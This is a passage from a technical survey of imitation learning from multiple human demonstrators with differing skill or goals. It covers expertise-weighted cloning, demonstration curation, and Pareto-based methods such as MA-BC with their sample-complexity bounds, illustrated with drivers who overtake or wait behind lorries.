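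A learner that models the noise can do better by inferring which true weights would produce these percentages. In simulations with 500 teachers, this method reliably found the best action even when that action was the least popular. The method is designed for problems with a single state, and it can identify the best action only when the choices contain enough information. With more features, two different sets of true weights can lead to exactly the same distribution of choices while making different actions best. No amount of data can then show which set is right, and in the worst case no algorithm does better than the random mixture.

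All of this assumes that there is one true set of weights. The two experts in the earlier three-action example have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we treat (0.5, 0.5) as the true weights, each expert is off by 0.5 on both. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound then allows a loss of 20, but the best possible return is only 8.33, so it guarantees nothing. Neither expert holds those weights anyway. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that pooling teachers with widely divergent rewards may not give coherent behaviour.

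They defend the assumption for moral questions with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people may share moral rules as speakers share a grammar, and lapses of attention and memory distort what they do. This seems plausible for differences caused by such lapses, but it is much less plausible for disagreements that remain after careful thought, such as how much danger a driver in a hurry may impose on a cyclist.

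### Weighting operators by skill

If operators share a goal but differ in skill, counting them equally wastes information. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model each operator as a blend of the optimal policy and random choice:

$$\pi_i(a \mid x) = \rho_i(x)\, \pi^\star(a \mid x) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(x)}{|A|}$$

Here $\rho_i(x)$ is operator $i$'s expertise in state $x$, between 0 and 1, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The learner fits the optimal policy and each operator's expertise together by maximum likelihood. It needs labels for which operator produced each record, but no quality scores.

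A version for continuous actions was tested on a simulated robot arm that has to put a square nut on a peg, using data from six people of varying skill. The percentages are success rates.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Cloning | With estimated expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worse operators | 100 | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Two better operators | 100 | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Better and worse together | 200 | 73.3% | 77.3% |
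| All six operators | 300 | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Adding the two worst operators' demonstrations to those of the two best raised cloning's success from 66.0% to 73.3%. Some of this gain must come from doubling the data, and 200 demonstrations from good operators might well have done better. But with only these six operators' demonstrations available, discarding the weaker operators' data would have lowered cloning's success. Estimating expertise helped with the smaller datasets but made no difference when the learner had data from all six operators.

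The more recent method from Pan and colleagues models each demonstrator as mixing one shared optimal policy with one shared suboptimal policy. It estimates each person's expertise by training a classifier to predict who produced each record. If two people contribute equally and have expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1, an optimal action came from the first with probability 0.9, so the classifier's predictions can be used to infer which actions are probably optimal. The learner uses those inferences to update its expertise estimates, then repeats the process. Afterwards, the policy trains in a simulator, where it receives more reward for actions that look optimal.

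With six demonstrators whose expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the method scored 6,085 on a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk. Cloning scored 1,342, and a comparison method given only the optimal records scored 5,660. When everyone's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15, the method still scored 5,932. At first, only 52% of the records it labelled optimal were optimal, but practice and relabelling raised this to 98%. The demonstrators were simulated, however, by mixing records from a fully trained policy and an earlier version of it, so the data matched the method's assumptions exactly.

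Neither set of experiments includes a skilled operator with unusual values, but we can work out how the models would treat one. Suppose that nine operators always overtake the lorry and a tenth always stays behind, with three actions available. In Beliaev and colleagues' model, the most likely explanation is that overtaking is optimal, the nine have an expertise of 1, and the tenth has an expertise of 0 and chooses at random. The tenth operator's records then have no effect on the learned policy. The model would classify this driver as having no skill, even though their choices are perfectly consistent. A driver choosing at random would stay behind 20 lorries in a row only once in about 3.5 billion attempts.

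Pan and colleagues' model can describe consistent but suboptimal behaviour, but it has only one category for it. If nervous beginners also stay behind lorries, the cautious expert's choice will look like theirs and probably get a low score. The method's few expert checks wouldn't help, because they only determine whether to swap the two labels for the whole dataset.

### Robot data from several operators

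Real operators also differ for reasons other than mistakes or different goals. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) describes people using two robot arms to split an egg. Each person brought the arms together in a characteristic place, even when the task and surroundings were the same. The place also shifted when the same person worked in different rooms, apparently because the height of the equipment changed their posture.

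Such harmless differences can still make a policy worse. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on 50 demonstrations of the square-nut task and then added 50 from another operator. The original policy succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding the most compatible operator's data raised this to 54.3%, while adding the least compatible operator's data lowered it to 27.3%.

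Their measure of compatibility compares each new action $a$ with what the existing policy would do. If the state $x$ is familiar, the score is

$$M = 1 - \min\!\left(\frac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(x) - a)^2}{\lambda},\, 1\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how large a difference makes an action fully incompatible. If the state is unfamiliar, meaning that several copies of the policy disagree about what to do, any action scores 1. Removing low-scoring records raised the least compatible operator's result from 27.3% to 37.3%, which is still no better than leaving that operator out.

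Guiding people while they recorded demonstrations worked better. In a test with a real robot arm that slides a fried egg onto a plate, the first policy succeeded 60% of the time. Four people then each added five demonstrations without guidance, and average success fell to 30%, partly because some of them tilted the pan sideways instead of forwards. After the same people received feedback on where they differed from the original operator, they recorded demonstrations that raised success to 85%.

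This method treats the first operator's way as the right one. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that if, for example, the first operator pours the cereal before the milk, the system will steer everyone else towards doing the same, whatever they prefer. Probably nobody minds being steered in how they tilt a pan, but a cautious driver would have good reason to object if the system coached them to overtake.

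Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, try to keep some differences between operators and remove others. They argue that different paths to an object are useful alternatives, while different speeds along the same path only make the policy harder to learn. Their method predicts the typical speed for each situation and stretches or compresses the recorded motion to match it. Doing this throughout training raised the average score on four real-robot tasks from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain they got from using 2.5 times as much pre-training data. This seems sensible for folding shorts, but it would fail badly for our two drivers, because they disagree about speed.

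A simpler approach is to train only on the best demonstrations. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for selecting them on the six-operator square-nut data, this time with a diffusion policy. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7% success, compared with 76.5% for the shortest 150 and 70.7% for a random 150. Across the main experiments, training on a selected subset never did significantly better than training on the full dataset, though the results don't rule out modest gains.

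Some ways of selecting demonstrations made the policy much worse. Choosing 75 demonstrations for the diversity of their paths gave 41.7%, against 62.5% for a random 75. This method kept 51 demonstrations from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled, so some of the diversity it selected may have been clumsiness. Another score, meant to measure smoothness, ranked demonstrations almost exactly by length, and Xu and colleagues show that shuffling the recorded positions into a random order would not change the score.

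Influence methods avoid such proxies by estimating how each demonstration affects the trained policy's success, as *CUPID* (2025) does. Xu and colleagues' version reached 82.0% success when it kept three quarters of the square-nut data, which was not a significant improvement on using all of it. Influence methods can be more useful when the data contain several tasks. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) tested a robot on picking up and placing a banana, using demonstrations recorded with various objects. Training on the most helpful half of the data gave 93.3% success, well above the result with all of it. Many of the discarded demonstrations simply showed the robot doing something else, so they weren't necessarily bad. An influence score does not distinguish poor work from work towards another goal, and it depends entirely on whose definition of success the developer uses.

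### Telling error from a difference in goals

To decide whether to average out a disagreement between operators or respect it, a developer should first record which operator took each action. Suppose that operators overtake in 70% of similar situations and that there are 20 records per person. If everyone has the same tendency to overtake and varies at random, the standard deviation of the individual overtaking rates should be about 0.10. If 70% of people always overtake and the rest never do, it will be about 0.46. A value near 0.10 therefore suggests noise, while one near 0.46 suggests stable differences between people.

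Stable differences could still come from skill or habit, so the next step is to score each person's driving on speed and safety separately. A driver who is slower and less safe than a colleague on the same roads probably needs more practice, while one who is slower but safer may be making a different trade-off. This only works if the list of objectives is complete. A driver who goes gently for a carsick passenger will look unskilled to anyone who measures only speed and collisions.

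Developers can also check whether an operator with a low expertise score is predictable by training a small policy on half of that person's records and testing how well it predicts the other half. If it does much better than chance, the model that describes the person's choices as random is wrong, though the person might still be repeating the same mistake.

Measuring the value of the data can also help developers tell errors from differences in preference. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) gives a way to measure this value. If a mixed dataset needs $k$ times as many demonstrations as one from good operators to reach the same success rate, each mixed demonstration is worth $1/k$ of a good one. For example, if 300 mixed demonstrations match 200 good ones, each mixed demonstration is worth two thirds of a good one. Developers could repeat this calculation with separate tests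 for speed and safety. Data that lower performance on both tests probably contain errors, while data that lower speed but improve safety may come from an operator who prioritizes safety over speed.

Finally, they can ask the operators. The people plating eggs changed their technique after one or two rounds of feedback, which suggests that they had no strong attachment to the old one, although they may just have been following instructions. It would be more informative to show operators both ways of doing the task, explain the consequences of each, and let them choose. If a driver watches the overtaking clip, agrees that overtaking is faster and still prefers to stay behind the lorry, that choice reflects a preference and should not be treated as an error to be averaged away with more data.

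## Can experts be kept separate without wasting data?

If a developer knows that two operators want different things, the obvious precaution is to clone each one separately. This is safe if both are experts on the Pareto front. If a clone scores nearly as well as its expert on every objective, no other policy can be far ahead of the clone on all of them at once, because no policy dominates the expert.

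Sheebaelhamd and colleagues make this precise with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A policy is approximately Pareto optimal if no other policy beats its expected return by at least $\varepsilon$ on every objective and by more than $\varepsilon$ on at least one. Their printed formula has "there exists" where their written explanation requires "there does not exist". The explanation must be the intended version, because the formula as printed would admit bad policies and exclude perfect ones.

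### The price of training each expert alone

A clone that treats each state separately learns nothing about a state missing from its records. Suppose a state makes up a fraction $p$ of an expert's behaviour and the developer draws $N$ independent samples. The state is missing from all of them with probability $(1-p)^N$, and then the clone has to guess. Its contribution to the clone's error rate is therefore at most

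$$p\,(1-p)^N \;\le\; \frac{1}{eN}, \qquad e \approx 2.718$$

A state contributes most to the error when $p$ is close to $1/N$, because more common states almost always appear in the data and rarer ones hardly affect the average. Summing over all $|X|$ states gives an error rate of at most $|X|/(eN)$.

One mistake can cost much more than one step's reward, because it may put the car somewhere the expert never went. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the rest of the trip is worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the car can make its mistake at any step of a trip with roughly that effective length. This gives two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $N_\ell$ samples from expert $\ell$, separate training guarantees a loss of at most

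$$\varepsilon = \frac{|X|}{e\,(1-\gamma)^2\, N_\ell}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the two factors multiply the error rate by 100.

Better algorithms can't avoid this loss in general. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, $H$, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that cloning a deterministic expert from $N$ recorded trips loses at most about $|X|H^2/N$, and that in the worst case no algorithm does better by more than a constant factor. This holds even if the learner can question the expert while practising, because it still has no information about states that never came up. Knowing exactly how actions change the state does reduce the loss, by a factor of at least $\sqrt{H}$.

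*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a bound that does not depend explicitly on trip length but still depends on the number of states. With probability $1-\delta$, the squared distance between the distributions of the clone's trips and the expert's is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trips and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner considers. With three actions and 1,000 states, there are $3^{1000}$ deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 1,099.

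If ten drivers differ only in what they do behind lorries, training a separate policy for each still requires all ten to demonstrate stopping at red lights.

### Moving along the front one state at a time

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' alternative is based on the idea that experts with different aims can still agree in many states. They motivate it with a theorem about neighbours on the Pareto front. Two policies, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, are neighbours if, for some weighting of the objectives, the optimal returns form exactly the line segment from $J(\pi_A)$ to $J(\pi_B)$. According to the theorem, if two deterministic neighbours differ in $k$ states, changing the action in those $k$ states one at a time, in some order, can turn one policy into the other without leaving the front.

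The proof uses the fact that both policies are optimal for the same weighted sum.

1. Apply the weights $w$ to the vector reward, so that each action earns the single number $w \cdot r(x,a)$. Both $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ earn the highest possible total of this reward.
2. With only one reward to maximise, an optimal policy takes a best action in every state, counting future rewards as well as immediate ones. Where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ differ, their two actions must therefore be equally good.
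3. A policy that copies $\pi_A$ in some states and $\pi_B$ in the others also takes a best action everywhere. It is optimal too, so its return lies on the segment.
4. No policy dominates a point on the segment. A dominating return would have at least as high a weighted total, so it would have to lie on the segment itself, but moving along the segment gains on one objective only by losing on another.
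5. Start with $\pi_A$ and switch the $k$ states to $\pi_B$'s actions one by one. Every policy along the way is a combination of the kind in step 3.

Suppose a road has five identical lorries, each with the original scores, and there is no discounting. With a weight of 0.6 on speed, overtaking at once and waiting for the passing lane are each worth 0.6 per lorry, while staying behind is worth 0.4. Overtaking every time, which totals (5, 0), and waiting every time, which totals (3, 3), are therefore neighbours. Switching from overtaking to waiting one lorry at a time gives totals of (4.6, 0.6), (4.2, 1.2), (3.8, 1.8) and (3.4, 2.4) in between. All of these are worth 3 at these weights, and none is dominated.

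The speed operator and the safety operator aren't neighbours, because no single weighting makes overtaking and staying behind both best actions. A car that overtakes three of the lorries and stays behind the other two scores (3, 2), which is worse than waiting every time. The theorem makes it safe to combine the actions of neighbours, but not those of every pair of experts on the front.

Step 2 also needs an assumption that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues don't state. A policy can earn the best possible return and still have a terrible action in a state it never reaches. If $\pi_A$ always takes the motorway, its instructions for mountain bends don't affect its return. A policy that follows $\pi_B$ into the mountains and then takes the bends as $\pi_A$ would could do very badly. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) rule this out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* by assuming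 that a trip may start in any state. Without that assumption, some state-by-state combinations can fall off the front. The path still exists if the policy is changed in the right order: first in the states that only $\pi_B$ visits, then in the states that both visit, then in the rest.

Li and colleagues had already proved a stronger result, that in almost all problems policies at neighbouring corners of the front differ in just one state. The exceptions have probability zero if the rewards and transitions are drawn at random from a continuous range. But test problems tend to use repeated whole numbers, which makes ties common. Because of such ties, the problem with five identical lorries is an exception, and its two neighbouring policies differ at all five. The newer theorem covers these cases.

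Neither result shows that experts agree in most states. $k$ can be as large as the total number of states on the road, and experts at opposite ends of the front may be many changes apart. The error bound for Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm doesn't depend on the path theorem. The developer has to find out from the records whether ten drivers disagree in 20 states or 800.

### Sharing everything except the disputed states

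Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC) starts with a separate dataset for each expert and looks for states in which two experts' recorded actions differ. It removes all records of these states from the combined data, which leaves a common pool. It then clones each expert from that expert's own records plus the common pool.

Suppose a fast driver and a cautious driver have recorded the following.

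| State | Fast driver's records | Cautious driver's records | Fast driver's policy | Cautious driver's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Behind a lorry | Overtakes | Stays behind | Overtakes | Stays behind |
| Roundabout | Gives way | None | Gives way | Gives way |
| Wet bend | None | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Level crossing | None | None | Guesses | Guesses |

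MA-BC needs less data from each driver because, at the roundabout and the wet bend, each policy uses an action that its own driver never recorded. It treats two experts as agreeing until it has evidence that they don't, which is a risk because the fast driver might not slow down for wet bends.

MA-BC learns one policy per expert, without merging the experts, ranking them or compromising between them. In the earlier three-action example, the experts disagree in the only state, so MA-BC gives the same result as separate training.

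An earlier approach selects people instead of states. In *Select to Perfect*, Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024) use datasets that score only the collective outcome, such as the number of incidents in a stretch of traffic. They estimate how much the score changes, on average, when a given driver replaces a randomly chosen one, and imitate only the drivers who improve it. This is useful for excluding a driver who causes accidents, but it keeps or discards each driver's data as a whole. If two good drivers disagree only about how to behave around lorries, the developer has to either keep the conflicting lorry data or discard everything from one driver, including usable data on red lights.

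MA-BC can still waste data when there are many experts. If nine drivers act the same way in a state and the tenth acts differently, MA-BC drops that state from the common pool and has to learn each driver's policy there from that driver's data alone. A rule that let the nine share data with each other would need less of it.

### The error bound and the overlap between experts

Let $K$ be the number of states in which the experts' true policies differ, $N$ the total number of samples, and $N_\ell$ the number from expert $\ell$. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that expert $\ell$'s policy is approximately Pareto optimal with tolerance

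$$\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{1}{e(1-\gamma)^2}\left( C_\ell\,\frac{|X|-K}{N} + \frac{K}{N_\ell}\right)$$

The first term is the error from states where all the experts agree. Every expert's data count there, so this term shrinks with $N$. The second term is the error from disputed states, where only the expert's own data count. The proof assumes that the policy is wrong in any disputed state its own expert never recorded, so the bound already allows for actions wrongly borrowed from other experts, such as slowing for the wet bend.

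The factor $C_\ell$ is called the concentrability coefficient. It measures how well the pooled data cover the states that expert $\ell$ visits:

$$C_\ell = \max_{x\ \text{shared}} \frac{\nu^{\ell}(x)}{\nu^{\text{data}}(x)}$$

Here $\nu^{\ell}(x)$ is expert $\ell$'s occupancy of state $x$, and $\nu^{\text{data}}(x)$ is the average occupancy across experts, weighted by how much data each one supplied. If all ten drivers visit the shared states equally often, $C_\ell = 1$ for each of them. If only one driver uses the mountain roads, the average occupancy there is a tenth of that driver's own, so $C_\ell = 10$. The other nine drivers would take the bends in the same way, but their data doesn't include any bends.

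The same ratio is standard in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded actions and rewards without trying anything itself. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a version for a single target policy, which is small when the data cover what that policy does. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that covering one policy is a much weaker requirement than covering every possible policy. For example, the data don't need to include driving into a ditch if no expert does it.

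### How many samples each expert needs

Suppose 20 of 1,000 states are in dispute. Ten experts supply equal amounts of data, the discount factor is 0.9, and the overlap is perfect, so $C_\ell = 1$. The tolerance is 0.5, which is 5% of the largest possible return of 10.

Separate training needs

$$N_\ell = \frac{1000}{e \times 0.1^2 \times 0.5} \approx 73{,}600$$

samples from each expert. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also quote a standard guarantee for separate training that leaves out the constant $e$. It would give 200,000, but comparing that with MA-BC's bound would exaggerate the saving.

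For MA-BC, they derive a simple rule by splitting the tolerance equally between the shared and disputed states. The shared states then need about 147,000 samples in total, or 14,700 from each expert. The disputed states need only about 2,900 from each expert, and the same samples serve both purposes, so 14,700 each is enough, which is a fifth of what separate training needs.

Splitting the tolerance in half is convenient but not efficient. Using the original bound directly gives

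$$N_\ell = \frac{980/10 + 20}{e \times 0.1^2 \times 0.5} \approx 8{,}700$$

More experts would further reduce the number of samples each one needs, up to a point. With 100 experts and the same 20 disputed states, each expert needs about 2,200 samples. Each needs at least about 1,500 however many experts there are, because other experts' data don't help in the disputed states. In practice, the number of disputed states probably grows with the number of experts, since a single dissenter is enough to create a dispute. With ten experts and 500 disputed states, each would need about 40,500 samples.

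The gain also depends on overlap. With the original ten experts and 20 disputed states, the bound gives these figures.

| Concentrability $C_\ell$ | Samples needed from each expert |
|---|---|
| 1 (perfect overlap) | 8,700 |
| 2 | 15,900 |
| 5 | 37,500 |
| 10 (no overlap) | 73,600 |

At $C_\ell = 10$ the saving disappears. The simpler rule would require 147,000 samples each, twice as many as separate training, but only because it splits the tolerance crudely.

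These figures may be too pessimistic when the overlap is poor in only a few places. The bound applies the worst ratio to every shared state, but the proof also works if each state keeps its own ratio, and the bound then depends on the average ratio instead of the maximum. Suppose an expert is the only visitor to 50 rarely used states and visits the other 930 shared states as often as everyone else. Using the maximum ratio of 10 gives 73,600 samples, while using the average gives about 12,000.

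A sample in this theory is a single state and action, drawn independently of the others. A developer can draw one by following a driver, stopping after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and keeping only the last state and action. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this takes ten steps on average, so 14,700 samples require about 147,000 steps. Developers would normally keep all the steps, but neighbouring steps of a trip are too alike to count as independent samples.

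### Why no algorithm can do much better

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm that learns offline and returns one policy per expert, there is a task with two experts and two objectives on which its error is at least a constant times the same two terms, until almost no reward is left to lose. The shorter theorem in the main text has only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the term for the disputed states, but the proof in the appendix establishes both factors.

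The task has a common area and a private area for each expert. Expert $\ell$ enters the common area with probability $p_\ell$ and otherwise goes to their own private area. In every state, one of two actions is right. The right action earns a reward and leads to a fresh state in the same area, while the wrong one ends all future rewards. Each area includes many rare states, and the learner can only guess at random in states that never appear in the data. It may meet such a state at any step, and a wrong guess loses all later rewards, so the loss grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

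Both experts' records help in the common area, but only expert $\ell$'s own records help in expert $\ell$'s private area. The concentrability coefficient works out as

$$C_\ell = \frac{N p_\ell}{N_1 p_1 + N_2 p_2}$$

Suppose two experts contribute equal datasets and enter the common area with probabilities $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.1$. The ratio of each expert's probability to the average of the two is 1.67 for the first expert and 0.33 for the second. The second expert rarely enters the common area and benefits from the data of the first, who goes there five times as often, while the first gains little from the second's data.

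This is a worst case in which seeing one state reveals nothing about the others. Real driving situations resemble one another, so a neural network that has learned to stop at 50 red lights will probably stop at the 51st. It may therefore need far less data than the bounds suggest, whether it trains on data from one driver or ten. That would also reduce the data needed for separate training, and the theory doesn't show how much of MA-BC's advantage would remain.

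### Experiments on three grids

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues compared pooled cloning, separate cloning and MA-BC on three simulated tasks with discrete states. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine chooses between small treasures nearby and larger ones further away, and loses a point for every step. In Resource Gathering, an agent collects gold and gems and tries to avoid enemies. In the Slippery Y-Maze, an agent climbs a corridor of 20 squares, with a 10% chance of dying at each step, and then turns right for gold or left for a gem.

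Each task had two objectives and one expert for each, taken from opposite ends of the front. The error was how far some point on the front beat the learned policy on both objectives, after rescaling them to a common range. Over 100 trials, separate cloning converged to the front on every task, unlike pooled cloning, and MA-BC converged with less data.

In the Y-Maze, both experts want to leave the dangerous corridor as fast as possible, so they agree on every square of it except the fork at the top. They must also disagree all along both branches, because the agent may start on any square, and a gold-seeker who starts on the gem branch has to turn round and cross the fork again. On these branches, the pooled policy can turn back and return to danger. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe the fork as the only point of disagreement and blame it for the pooled policy's failure, but this can't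 be the full explanation. If the experts disagreed only at the fork, the pooled policy would choose a branch at random once and carry on to the gold or the gem, and no policy would dominate that.

The experiments also confirmed that overlap matters. On the task from the lower bound, where the concentrability coefficient can be calculated exactly, MA-BC's lead over separate cloning grew as the coefficient fell. In Deep Sea Treasure and Resource Gathering, the lead grew as the starting positions became more random, because the two experts' paths then crossed more often.

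Borrowing caused some errors when data were scarce. With five recorded trips from each Deep Sea Treasure expert, the policy for the expert who wanted to save time borrowed many moves from the treasure-seeker. Most were useful, but in four places they led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 trips from each expert, the time-saver's own trips included three of these places, so MA-BC detected the conflict there and used the time-saver's moves instead.

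In a disputed state that only the other expert has recorded, borrowing is worse than guessing, because the borrowed move is not the one this expert prefers, while a random choice among four moves might be. MA-BC still does better overall because such states were a small part of the data it borrowed.

### Pooling nearby states in continuous control

The rule for finding disputes fails when states are continuous. Two drivers almost never have exactly the same speed, position and distance to the car in front, so their datasets share almost no states to compare.

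Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore extend MA-BC to pool states that are close together. A policy borrows another expert's record $(x', a')$ if its own expert has a record $(x, a)$ with

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert a - a' \rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The developer chooses the distance $\delta$. The constant $L$ is the fastest rate at which the expert's action changes with the state. For example, if a driver's steering angle changes by at most 2 degrees per metre of road position, a record from half a metre away is compatible when its steering angle differs by at most 1 degree.

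They tested this on a simulated drone whose state has 12 numbers, including position, tilt and speed, and whose action has four. One expert followed its target closely, and the other saved energy. When there was little data, a large $\delta$ greatly improved the copy of the energy-saving expert. With more data, a small $\delta$ gave the lowest error, and the best value was smaller with 100 samples than with 40. For a fixed amount of data, increasing $\delta$ first reduced the error, then raised it as more of the borrowed actions came from situations that were not really comparable.

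In the grid tasks, this sort of bias disappears as each expert's own records reach the disputed states, but in continuous control it remains if $\delta$ stays fixed. Two experts can differ slightly but consistently, by less than the rule allows, and the borrowed records then bias each policy towards the other however much data there is. The developer has to reduce $\delta$ as the dataset grows, but nobody has yet proved how fast it should shrink, or that MA-BC converges at all in continuous control.

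The drone test was also fairly easy. The experts' controllers were linear functions of the state, and their objectives were only half as far apart as the set-up allowed. The researchers calculated $L$ from the experts' true controllers, but a developer working with human operators would not have those controllers.

### When the assumptions fail

Most of the proof does not require the experts to be on the Pareto front. It shows that each policy's return is close to its own expert's return on every objective, which holds for any deterministic operator, good or bad. Only the last step uses the Pareto assumption. If one operator tailgates lorries and gains nothing by it, MA-BC will produce an accurate copy of a dominated policy. This does not affect the other operators' policies as long as their own records include the states where the tailgater acts differently.

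For the same reason, MA-BC doesn't correct mistakes. It treats every conflict as a difference in aims, so it preserves a novice's errors, including independent ones that a majority vote can remove.

Occasional slips are a bigger practical problem, because the main theorem assumes that each expert always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose two drivers agree about a junction, but each does something else there by accident 1% of the time. If each has recorded 100 visits, there is about an 87% chance that the data contains at least one slip, and a single slip is normally enough to make the junction disputed. Each policy then learns the junction only from its own driver's records. Those 100 visits are enough to learn it well, but the common pool shrinks as records accumulate. A developer could require several conflicting records before declaring a dispute, but this would miss some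 real disputes. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues argue that an expert who randomises on purpose is less of a problem, because all of that expert's actions must be equally good under the same weights.

MA-BC also needs to know which expert produced each record. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues give a version for unlabelled data, which needs further assumptions.

The guarantee covers average returns, so a policy can meet it and still make rare but serious errors. Suppose a disputed state makes up one in 10,000 of the cautious driver's moments. With 8,700 samples, there is a 42% chance that the cautious driver's records don't include it. If the fast driver's records do, the cautious driver's policy will copy the fast driver there. This adds only about 0.004 to the loss, less than 1% of the tolerance of 0.5, because the bound assumes that each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a crash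 is a thousand times worse than a delay would have to fit both into that range, and the same tolerance would then be far too loose to be useful. It would be sensible to list the states where a policy relies entirely on other drivers' actions and ask the driver about the dangerous ones.

Some of these borrowed actions will be valuable. Data from a cautious driver who never overtakes has no examples of being beside a lorry in the oncoming lane. If the car ends up there by mistake, it is much better to finish the manoeuvre as the fast driver would than to guess.

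Even when all the assumptions hold, the experts' policies may not suit someone whose preferences lie between theirs. If the two experts are neighbours, the path theorem offers a way to make new policies, by switching states from one expert's action to the other's. For example, where one neighbour overtakes every lorry and the other always waits, this would let a user choose how many of the five lorries to overtake. With the speed operator and the safety operator, the same procedure gives dominated policies. A developer can't tell from actions alone whether two experts are neighbours, so offering anything between their policies requires some knowledge of the rewards.

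## Can a learner tell whose data is whose, and what each person wanted?

Separate cloning and MA-BC both require each record to be labelled with the expert who produced it. Many datasets lack these labels. A hire company's cars may log every trip but not who was driving, and a developer who buys comparisons may receive them without annotator names. Even when labels are available, they show only what each person did, not what that person was trying to achieve.

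### Linking actions that occur on the same trip

For unlabelled demonstrations, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues give a version of MA-BC that first scans the mixed data for states with more than one recorded action. It treats these states as disputed and adds the records of all other states to the common pool. It is harder to work out which of the disputed actions come from the same people. For example, the drivers who overtake lorries may or may not be the ones who drive through amber lights.

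One person drives the whole of each trip, so the algorithm can use trips to link actions by the same person. It builds a consistency graph, which has a node for every action recorded in a disputed state, and connects two nodes if a single trip contains both actions. It then treats each connected group of nodes as one expert.

Suppose the data come from two drivers who disagree in three states.

| State | Fast driver | Cautious driver |
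|---|---|---|
| Behind a lorry | Overtakes | Stays behind |
| Amber light | Drives on | Stops |
| Joining a motorway | Pulls out ahead of a van | Lets the van pass |

The graph has six nodes. On one trip, a driver overtakes a lorry and drives through an amber light. On another, a driver goes through an amber light and pulls out ahead of a van. Together these trips connect all three of the fast driver's actions, though neither contains all three. Two similar trips connect the cautious driver's actions. No line joins the two groups, so the algorithm finds two experts and clones each from its own group plus the common pool.

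If the cautious driver never meets a lorry or an amber light on the way to the motorway, "lets the van pass" has no lines, so the algorithm counts it as a third expert. A developer who knew there were only two drivers could work out by elimination whose choice it was, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

With $K$ disputed states, a chain of $K-1$ links is enough to connect an expert's actions. Let $p$ be the chance that one sample contains the least common of these links. If the $N$ samples are independent, the chance that at least one link is missing is at most

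$$(K-1)(1-p)^N$$

because all $N$ samples miss a given link with probability at most $(1-p)^N$. With three disputed states, $p = 0.05$ and 100 trips, this is 1.2%. With 20 disputed states it is 11%, but another 100 trips would bring it below 0.1%. Rare combinations take much longer. If one link appears on only one trip in 1,000, it takes about 7,600 trips to bring the bound for 20 states below 1%. The error bound is otherwise the same as with labelled data.

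The formula must be applied carefully when some experts supply little data. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues define $p$ over the whole mixed dataset, but a link on one of the fast driver's trips doesn't connect any of the cautious driver's actions. If the cautious driver makes a tenth of the trips and the link appears on 5% of those, the relevant $p$ is 0.005, and 100 trips are far too few. The theorem also has to assume a separate source of links, because the rest of the theory samples single moments, which can't link two states.

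A third expert can break the method altogether. Suppose that drivers A and B both overtake lorries and C stays behind. At amber lights, A drives on, B brakes hard and C coasts to a stop. A's trips link overtaking to driving on, and B's link it to braking hard. Both links share the node for overtaking, so the method puts A and B in one group. The policy cloned from that group overtakes the lorry and then chooses at random at the light, which is the same problem that pooling causes.

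Sheebaelhamd and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all experts take different actions in every disputed state. For two experts this is true by definition. For more than two it will rarely be true, because each would need a different action. Three drivers, for example, can't all differ in a state with only two actions. The researchers also describe a version that compares whole trips. It links two trips if they share a disputed state and never contradict each other, then searches for sets of trips that are all linked to one another. That search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case, and they leave it to future work.

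Mistakes can also merge experts. If 100 trips each pass through all three disputed states and drivers make a mistake 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance of at least one mistake. A single trip on which the fast driver overtakes a lorry but stops at the light connects the two groups. The simplest protection is to record an anonymous number for each driver, which links each driver's trips without revealing who the driver is.

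### Hidden styles and shared goals

The graph needs discrete states, so it doesn't suit robots or steering, where researchers usually infer a hidden style instead. In InfoGAIL (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017), the policy receives a random code as an extra input, and a second network learns to predict that code from the policy's behaviour. Training rewards the policy for resembling the demonstrations and for making the code easy to predict, so different codes come to produce different styles. In simulated driving, the method separated overtaking on the left from overtaking on the right without labels.

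However, a learner can't tell from a style alone who was driving or what they were aiming for. One driver may overtake on both sides, and two drivers who disagree about safety may both overtake on the left.

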